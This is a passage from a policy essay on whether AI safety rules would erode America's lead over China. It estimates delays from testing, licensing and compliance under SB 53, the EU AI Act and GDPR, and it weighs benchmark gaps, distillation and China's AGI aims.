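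Critics say that this led investors to avoid Chinese technology, and investment did fall. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and roughly 20 percent in 2023, according to Wang. The share of Chinese venture fundraising from funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14 percent in 2021 to barely 1 percent by early 2025. Total fundraising in 2024 was close to its lowest in a decade.

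Investment totals can't show how much of the decline was due to the crackdown on companies such as Alibaba and Didi, because other events within the same few years could also have reduced investment. Chinese banking rules from 2018 had already cut off the largest private source of venture money inside the country. Washington threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges in a dispute over audits, and in 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. China's economic growth also slowed, and its property market fell.

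State money filled much of the gap. In 2024 state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of new money for Chinese venture funds. To the extent that the crackdown drove private investors away, it left young AI companies more dependent on the government and gave officials more of the financial influence that Cheng and Lim describe. The shift also brought in investors with the short deadlines and local loyalties that make guidance funds wasteful.

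This history gives opponents of American regulation only weak evidence against the rules that Congress and the states have considered. The most damaging actions came under competition, data security and education policy, and hardly any of them concerned AI models. Investors were frightened largely because officials acted without warning and companies had little chance of challenging them in court. An American developer would know its duties under the FRONTIER Act in advance and could sue over a penalty. The bill's emergency power to suspend a model comes closest to what investors feared in China, and they would care a good deal about how clearly the law limited it.

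## How much rules slow AI developers

People usually estimate the cost of AI rules in dollars or hours of paperwork, but neither shows how long the rules delay developers. A company may be able to comply with an expensive rule by hiring more people, without slowing down, while a rule that costs little can hold up a model for months if the company has to wait for an official's signature. Estimating the delay from the cost requires knowing what work the rule interrupts.

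### A month once, or a month every time

Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every six months and releases it at once, in months 6, 12, 18 and 24. If a law required a one-month test before each release, and the researchers started on the next model while the testers worked, the releases would move to months 7, 13, 19 and 25. Each would be a month late, and after ten years the delay would still be only a month. The company's own engineers would lose no time, because they could use each model as soon as it was finished.

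If research has to stop during the test, each model takes seven months instead of six, and the fourth comes out in month 28 instead of month 24.

If a duty instead takes 2 percent of the company's research capacity, the company does about 23.5 months' worth of research in 24 months, which puts it half a month behind. It would take a little over four years to fall a full month behind. This holds even if AI starts to speed up its own development, because the company still goes through the same stages at 98 percent of the speed. But half a month might matter more once that happens.

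The delay from licensing has no built-in limit. If an agency can review one model a month and companies submit six every five months, nearly five models will be waiting after two years. A new applicant will then wait about six months, including its own review, and later applicants will wait longer. Hiring a few more reviewers could eliminate the queue. A ban delays developers for as long as it is in force.

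| Rule | Delay to public release after two years | Delay to internal research after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One-month test while research continues | 1 month | None |
| One-month test while research stops | 4 months | 3 months |
| Duty that takes 2% of research capacity | Half a month | Half a month |
| License with a growing queue | About 6 months and rising | None, unless training also needs a license |

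If America leads by two or three months, as Asia Society estimates, a one-month test would use up a third to a half of its lead in public products but none of its lead in research. Whether the product lead or the research lead matters more depends on whether the countries are competing for customers or to build AGI.

A deadline can limit how long a licensing requirement delays a model's release. If a developer may release its model when officials haven't answered within 30 days, waiting for an answer can't delay the release by more than 30 days. The voluntary testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 has such a limit, and the FRONTIER Act's renewable emergency orders have a weaker one.

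Some proposals for slowing AI development deliberately leave the length of the delay open. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may run in a month, for example at 1 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares such caps with rules that fix development dates. Under a cap, development waits as long as safety research needs, while under fixed dates the danger depends on how well the research has gone by then. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent under a rule that begins with finding out how productive safety research is. Under that rule, customers lose 13 percent of the AI services they would otherwise have had over five years.

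That would be an excellent trade-off, but the result depends on a model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. If the research achieved little, a strict cap could delay development for years. The 13 percent also measures lost services, not months of delay, so it doesn't show how much of a lead over China would be lost.

### What frontier safety laws cost

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of the few attempts to compare the cost of safety laws with the American lead. It looks at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require disclosure, and the main technical work is testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons.

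Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already run such tests, have budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Since he expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, testing would add at most 0.1 percent. Some people he asked at AI companies suggested 1 percent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added about another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

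If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent increase in training costs reduces its advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, so on a logarithmic scale the loss is three to six days.

Alexander converts delay into money, which weakens the estimate because developers can't recover time spent waiting for a test by spending more. Alexander also bases the 1 percent figure on informal conversations with an unstated number of employees. Still, the conclusion about these particular laws would hold even if the estimate were several times too low.

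Alexander considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Training costs would double and the advantage would fall to five times, a loss of roughly four to seven months by his conversion. That would be longer than the entire lead Asia Society estimates. So his calculation supports these laws, but not every law that someone might add later.

He also compares safety rules with chip policy. He writes, using IFP projections, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If those figures are right, chip exports threaten America's lead much more than safety tests do.

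Official estimates are less helpful. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected SB 53 to cost the state's justice department about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight new employees, but gave no figure for what companies would spend. Its estimate was for a July draft of the bill, which would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030.

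A closer guide is a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden's AI order, which would have required frontier developers to report to the government every three months. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said this was far too low. The chief executive of a company that makes payment systems for shops thought each developer might spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

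Even the critics' estimates are small for these companies. One employee could do 333 hours of work in about two months. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and $815,500 is less than 0.2 percent of that. The paperwork could still cause delays if only a few senior researchers, whose time is much scarcer than money, knew enough to write the reports.

Rinehart distrusts official estimates, with good reason. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart asked chatbots instead, and the highest estimate for the Commerce rule was 1,140 hours in the first year. But the chatbots' estimates are also guesses, because they aren't based on observing anyone comply with the rule.

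When a duty applies may matter more than how much it costs. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 53 applies its duties mostly at deployment and gives companies 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. The shift to deployment moved the burden away from the research that supporters of the race argument most want to protect.

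The cost of a standing regulator is harder to estimate. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed measure that would create a state commission to oversee some frontier companies. It expected the measure to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally paid from fees and penalties. It said companies might change their research or investment plans in response, but called this uncertain. Any delay would depend on how the commission used its powers.

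### Europe's numbers and Europe's postponement

The best-known cost estimates for the European Union's AI Act predate the Act. In 2021 the European Commission published a study of its proposal, which found, according to DataGuidance's *EU*, that compliance would cost 17 percent of total AI investment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the Commission's figures to calculate that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and a total of €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

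CEPS (2021), a research institute that had helped write the Commission's study, replied that this misquoted its work. It had estimated that a new quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance is about €400,000, which may be where the number came from. A company pays the full amount only if it has no such system already. The requirement covers only high-risk AI, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of applications.

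People kept using the number after the correction. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still gives €400,000 and 17 percent as upper estimates, as though they were the same cost. The two are equal only for a project that costs about €2.4 million. For a $25 billion frontier model, 17 percent would be more than $4 billion, so the percentage doesn't hold for projects that large.

In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the trade group DIGITALEUROPE estimated the cost of the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, less than a third of the Center for Data Innovation's figure. It put the cost of Europe's cybersecurity rules at €60.2 billion. Both organizations wanted lighter rules, so their estimates of the AI Act's cost probably differ more because of their methods than their politics.

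Nobody has been able to check these forecasts, because the most demanding duties have not started. Providers of high-risk AI were supposed to begin complying on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed most of these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

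Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the burden had been "heavier than expected". They blamed some countries' delays in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies, and technical standards that were not ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

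The missing standards seem to account for much of the expected cost. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had promised to follow some of the rules early. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by at least 80 percent without standards or similar tools. The survey had only 44 responses and the companies were predicting their own costs, but it suggests that European governments made their law more expensive by preparing for it badly.

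Supporters of the race argument can reasonably cite the postponement as evidence that lawmakers underestimate the burden of their rules. But it is weak evidence that the Act slows frontier research, because the postponed duties concern particular uses of AI. Separate duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. The new law also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

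Critics on opposite sides doubt that the change will help much. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) had promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the Commission's whole package of digital reforms. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates too simple and warns that several of the amendments could make the law less certain. If so, companies that spent money preparing for 2026 may have to prepare again.

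### Lessons from the data protection law

Economists have better evidence about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because companies have had to follow it since May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect. They found that the amount European technology companies raised and the number of deals they made both fell relative to those of American companies.

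*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

Large companies coped better. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

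These studies show that a digital rule can do real damage quickly. But the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, thinks it is too simple to blame the GDPR for Europe's technology gap, and gives more weight to shallow and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Both could be right. The GDPR may have caused the sudden fall in investment in 2018, which bankruptcy law can't explain, but Europe already had few large technology companies by then.

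The GDPR is a poor guide to the effects of frontier AI laws. It covers almost any business that handles personal data, including a student who makes a free app and may abandon it rather than comply. SB 53's main duties cover only large companies, which have lawyers and a strong reason to keep developing AI. The GDPR is much more like laws on how businesses use AI, so its record is a warning to states that want to regulate every employer that uses a hiring tool.

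### China's waiting times and the missing comparison

China has several years of experience with tests before release, but good figures on the delay they cause are scarce. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites, calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed" and reports that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. Baidu opened the chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023, so the wait would have begun around the start of March, before the government had published its draft rules. The government probably spent much of that time deciding what to require.

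Approval became faster once the rules existed. By September 4, 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, eleven companies reportedly had permission to launch. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models passed "within weeks" once companies knew what documents to send. That may be true of the first favored companies, but it is hard to reconcile with Beijing officials' statement in 2026 that they had cut the average approval time from four months to two. The sources for Abiri's claim mostly give the number of approvals without giving the time each one took.

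An average also hides the worst cases. Bit Wise thinks some companies may be stuck in repeated rounds of testing for a long time. Others might launch abroad while they wait at home, and so lose fewer customers and less user feedback. Officials seem to read "public" broadly, so some companies that sell only to businesses may have to file too.

Chinese developers still produced strong models under the filing system. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, after the system had been in place for well over a year, and much of the narrowing between American and Chinese models' benchmark scores took place in 2024.

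It is hard to tell whether the rules slowed Chinese developers, because there is no unregulated China for comparison. Their progress doesn't prove that the rules did no harm, since they also had talented researchers, government money, cheap engineering and American models to learn from. Without the filing, they might have caught up two months sooner or no sooner at all, and benchmark scores can't show which. It is also hard to prove that the rules did harm, because when a Chinese model trails an American one, the cause could be the filing or a shortage of chips.

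Suppose Chinese models reach the public three months after comparable American ones, and each Chinese model spends two of those months waiting for approval. Chinese laboratories would then be only one month behind in development, and Chinese regulation would account for the other two months of the apparent American lead. If an American rule imposed the same two-month wait, the gap between public releases would shrink to one month. But if Chinese companies release model weights abroad without waiting for approval, the wait doesn't affect a gap measured from those releases.

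Researchers could compare Chinese AI products for the public with tools for factories, which can often skip the filing, or compare the same company's launch dates in China and abroad. Neither comparison would be a clean test, because companies choose which products to make and where to launch them first, but both would be more informative than citing DeepSeek.

Even a perfect comparison would mainly reveal the effect of testing products before release, because the filing doesn't restrict training.

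### Do clear rules speed things up?

Some people think good rules help companies move faster, because customers trust the product and managers know what the law allows. A European Parliament (2026) briefing reports the view that the AI Act could increase public trust and give companies enough legal certainty to innovate with more confidence. The ERNIE Bot episode fits this idea, since companies started launching products soon after China finished its rules.

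Abiri's strongest figures come from Britain's financial sandbox. Companies in it raised 15 percent more funding and were 50 percent more likely to raise capital. In another comparison, companies that completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as others. This larger difference is probably due more to the companies themselves than to the sandbox, because those that finish their tests are likely to have better products in the first place.

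Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow. Investors in that market have spent years unsure which laws apply to them, so their answers may not carry over to AI.

The evidence that rules slow AI developers is also indirect. After the Dodd-Frank Act, 90 percent of small banks in one survey reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. Britain delayed an AI bill after ministers worried that it might scare off investors. In Europe, companies had the text of the AI Act for two years and still didn't know how to comply, because it relied on unfinished standards.

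A clear law can be lenient or strict. A law that lets a company release a model once it publishes a form is clear, and so is a law that bans the model. The case for clear rules therefore counts against vague duties that companies come to understand only when someone sues them, and against leaving courts and agencies to improvise without a statute. It doesn't settle how much Congress should regulate.

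### Fifty state laws

OpenAI and Google have asked Congress to override state AI laws, partly because they fear having to follow fifty different sets of rules. There seems to be no good study of what differing state laws cost AI developers, so we have to look at the laws themselves.

State laws differ little so far for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope, apart from a few extra qualifications in New York. Both use the same computing and revenue thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the Illinois law and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core priorities as those two laws.

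Suppose all fifty states passed such laws and each required 333 hours of work a year, the Commerce Department's estimate for its own reporting rule. A company that started from scratch in every state would spend 16,650 hours, about a year's work for eight employees. If it could reuse 90 percent of its first report in the other states, it would need only about one employee. The duplicated work would be wasteful and irritating, but it would not slow a company that spends billions of dollars on a model.

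The case for a single law is stronger for businesses that use AI. Rinehart describes California privacy rules that require risk assessments from companies that use personal data in certain ways, and that let consumers opt out of some automated decisions. State economists expected these two requirements to cost about $1 billion in the first year, and assumed that each risk assessment would take 120 hours. At that rate, a company with 20 employees that had to do a separate assessment for each of ten states would spend 1,200 hours, or about 3 percent of its staff's annual working time, not counting any software changes.

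The cost to governments also varies between bills. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* quotes an estimate that AB 1018, a broad California bill on automated decisions, could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is at least a hundred times the $2 million a year that the justice department expected to spend on SB 53. AEI is a think tank that generally favors light regulation, but the estimate comes from the state.

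Laws like these would probably not delay the next frontier model, but they could delay its use in hospitals, schools and small companies. Alexander thinks America is most vulnerable to China in adoption, because he expects China to compete by putting slightly weaker models to work faster. If he is right, a patchwork of state rules for AI users would be a much bigger concern than all fifty states passing laws like SB 53.

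State rules would delay releases much more if they required approval first. Each additional state's reporting requirement adds a little work, but a company that wants to launch nationwide would have to wait for the slowest approval. If each of ten states had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding a model for an extra month, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would do so. With fifty states, the chance would be more than 99 percent. Congress could prevent this by reserving approval of frontier models to the federal government, without overriding the states' reporting requirements.

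## How large the American lead is and whether China wants the same prize

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. Estimates published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, partly because the gap narrowed and widened during the year, and partly because people tested different things.

### From weeks to nine months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark scores into one index. Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

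The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in hacking.

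The gap seemed nearly to close in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which then led the firm's index. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that K3 had overturned the belief that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. The article's full headline puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

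A week after the announcement, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases on average, while K3 never did.

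K3's weights were due for release that month, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so how far open models trail the frontier is a rough guide to how far China does. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British government estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

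America's measured lead grew in the autumn. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it uses private questions or withheld answers, and the lead of the best model over the best open-weight one rose from 3 points to 12. By early December it was 18 points, according to Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. Half of that gap came solely from the change to the test, and the last six points came mostly from better models that American companies released afterwards. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

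The most defensible estimate of America's lead in mid-2026 is four to eight months, and the lead has probably grown since. Asia Society estimated two or three months. A one-month test before each release would use up an eighth of an eight-month lead in public products, compared with a third or a half of the lead Asia Society estimated.

The premise that the American lead lasts is partly right. American developers have stayed ahead for more than three years, but they have kept each advance to themselves for only months. A lead of months is enough for supporters who believe a few months could be decisive when AGI arrives. But because the lead needs constant renewal, there is little support for the idea that America can secure it first and then take its time regulating.

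### Why the measurements disagree

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely cited annual survey, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports the survey's figure as 2.7 percent in March 2026. The narrowing that Abiri cites had already brought the gap down to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If the figures are comparable, China had stopped gaining by this measure. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3 percent the lowest on record, which can't be right unless it used a different measure.

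Abiri's percentages came from Chatbot Arena, which turns users' choices between anonymous answers into ratings. If the 2.7 percent figure comes from the same source and the ratings are near 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many users ask questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on a task that takes an engineer a week.

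CAISI's method helps show how a test's difficulty can hide a gap between models. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of answering a given question correctly are about 14 times V4's. On a question that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. On a question so easy that GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, V4 succeeds 98.6 percent of the time, a lead of about one percentage point.

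CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow this pattern:

| Test | Public questions? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (high school mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 42% | 78% | 80% |
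| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | Yes | 21% | 41% | 57% |

A test's difficulty and subject seem to affect such gaps at least as much as whether the test is private. People often attribute the gaps to Chinese developers training for the public tests, which may explain some of the difference on PortBench, a private test. But GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores, which is a good reason to trust its estimate more than a developer's.

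The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows with each American release until the next strong Chinese model. Many people wrote about the gap in the week Kimi K3 came out, when it was near its minimum.

Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies haven't released to the public. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, which did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. Outsiders know least about companies' internal models, which matter most if the race is about AI that builds its successors. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, including some waiting for the CAC's approval.

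Chinese models compare better with American ones on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, about a third of the $2.75 for Fable 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an American model, had already nearly matched that cost at $1.04 per task, and it scored two points higher than K3.

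### Chips, money and people

The largest American advantage is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than the final training of a model, so a company with few chips also tests fewer ideas.

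American export controls help maintain this gap. President Trump has approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest. Beijing had not yet cleared the imports when Egypt Independent covered the issue, and Paul Triolo said Chinese developers couldn't get enough domestic chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's chip shortage as large and growing, although smuggling and renting foreign computers reduce it.

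The reported gap in investment is even wider. Stanford counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026) notes that state guidance funds complicate the comparison. Spending by large companies also complicates it. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is more than Stanford's total for all of China.

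It is harder to tell which country leads in talent. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web. But Epoch AI finds that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower prices. America therefore still has a large stock of talent but is adding to it more slowly.

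Published research and open weights shrink the lead because followers can copy an idea without repeating the failed experiments behind it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But American companies also read Chinese papers and study Chinese open models. A follower also needs time to use what it learns. If training a new model takes three months, the leader has had three more months to advance by the time the copy is ready.

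Epoch AI concludes that copying and clever engineering probably can't make up for having a tenth of the computing power. It doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain after that because China may learn to make better chips. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap may be widening. Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement has begun to favor the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on. This would explain the autumn figures, but a few months of American releases would produce similar figures without it.

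### How much distillation explains

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

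The Chinese defense is partly right, since developers everywhere use distillation to make small models from their own large ones, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing products. The defense also doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about thousands of fraudulent accounts.

People also disagree about how much distillation contributes to China's progress. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee's chairman, finds that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic also attributes how close China is to distillation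 and to loopholes in export controls. It has an interest in that explanation because it wants the government to act against both.

The technical evidence suggests that distillation has a large but limited effect. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model with 32 billion parameters on the answers of its own R1, the copy scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80 percent. A copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 percent. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a model still has to learn by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

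Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get by with several times less computing power. If the saving is fourfold, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power performs as though it had 40 percent. Distillation could then be the biggest single reason that Chinese models are close, even if Chinese engineers still do most of the work. The American official and the people who spoke to Reuters may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

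According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's relative weakness in hacking supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models, possibly because American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which would leave a distiller with few useful examples. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking. A better test would be whether Chinese progress slows if American companies manage to cut off distillation.

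### Would a slower America mean a slower China?

Arbel and Tokson argue that a leading country can speed up its rival by showing what works. If so, the United States might slow China by slowing its own AI development. The size of this effect depends on how much progress Chinese developers could make on their own.

Suppose American developers now make one unit of progress a month and are eight units ahead. Chinese developers make *s* units a month through their own work and close a fraction *k* of the gap *G* each month by copying, so their monthly progress is *s* + *kG*. If *s* is 0.6 and *k* is 0.05, they make 0.6 + (0.05 × 8) = 1 unit a month and stay eight units behind.

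If a rule slows American progress by 20 percent, American developers make 9.6 units of progress in a year instead of 12. Chinese developers also make less progress, about 11.4 units, because they have less to copy. The rule reduces China's progress by about a quarter as much as America's, and the American lead falls to a little over six units. If the rule stays, China eventually slows to the American speed and the lead settles at four units. But if America slows below 0.6 units a month, China overtakes it.

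If American developers stopped completely, China would slow down more, but America would lose its whole lead. In this example, Chinese developers would catch up in about ten months, instead of the eight it would take at their earlier speed. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the tendency of Chinese developers to follow American ones is a better reason for modest rules than for a long unilateral pause.

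The argument is strongest if Chinese developers depend heavily on American discoveries and have few unused ideas of their own. The short delay between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 is evidence of this dependence, and so is distillation. But Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training, so they do much more than copy. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, its developers would keep improving as they got more chips, whatever America did. They could also use an American slowdown to absorb ideas that are already public.

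A rule's effect on the lead also depends on which part of American development it slows. A test before release delays Chinese developers' chance to study or distill a new model, while the American company's researchers keep working. Such a rule could lengthen America's lead in research, though the company could lose some customers. A limit on training could shorten that lead if Chinese developers can still learn from released models. Supporters of the race argument therefore have more reason to oppose limits on training than tests before release.

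### Does China want superintelligence?

People who make the race argument usually assume that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this race is largely an American narrative. A study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that Beijing does pursue general AI.

Official spending and planning mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Brookings describes China's national programs as ways to put AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that leading American laboratories bet on models that need enormous computing power, while China has organized itself around open development and rapid deployment. The commission is not inclined to play down the contest, since in 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like"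 program to reach AGI.

Xi's statements fit this account. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and for AI development focused on applications. A photograph in O'Brien (2026), *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, shows him at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Washington that September, he said AI must develop under human control. These statements show that AI is a high priority for Xi, but he doesn't set superintelligence as a national goal in them.

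Beijing's hesitation over Nvidia's chips is stronger evidence of its aims than its officials' speeches. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years would probably buy every good chip it could get. China instead weighed its developers' needs against its wish for a domestic chip industry, which makes more sense if it expects a long competition.

Some evidence supports Jamestown's view. In April 2023, the Politburo said China should pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot. Chinese companies have been clearer about their aims. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI the company's goal, Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going beyond it to superintelligence, and Zhipu wants to build a model that trains itself.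 Epoch AI also sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government is moving toward a bigger push for AGI.

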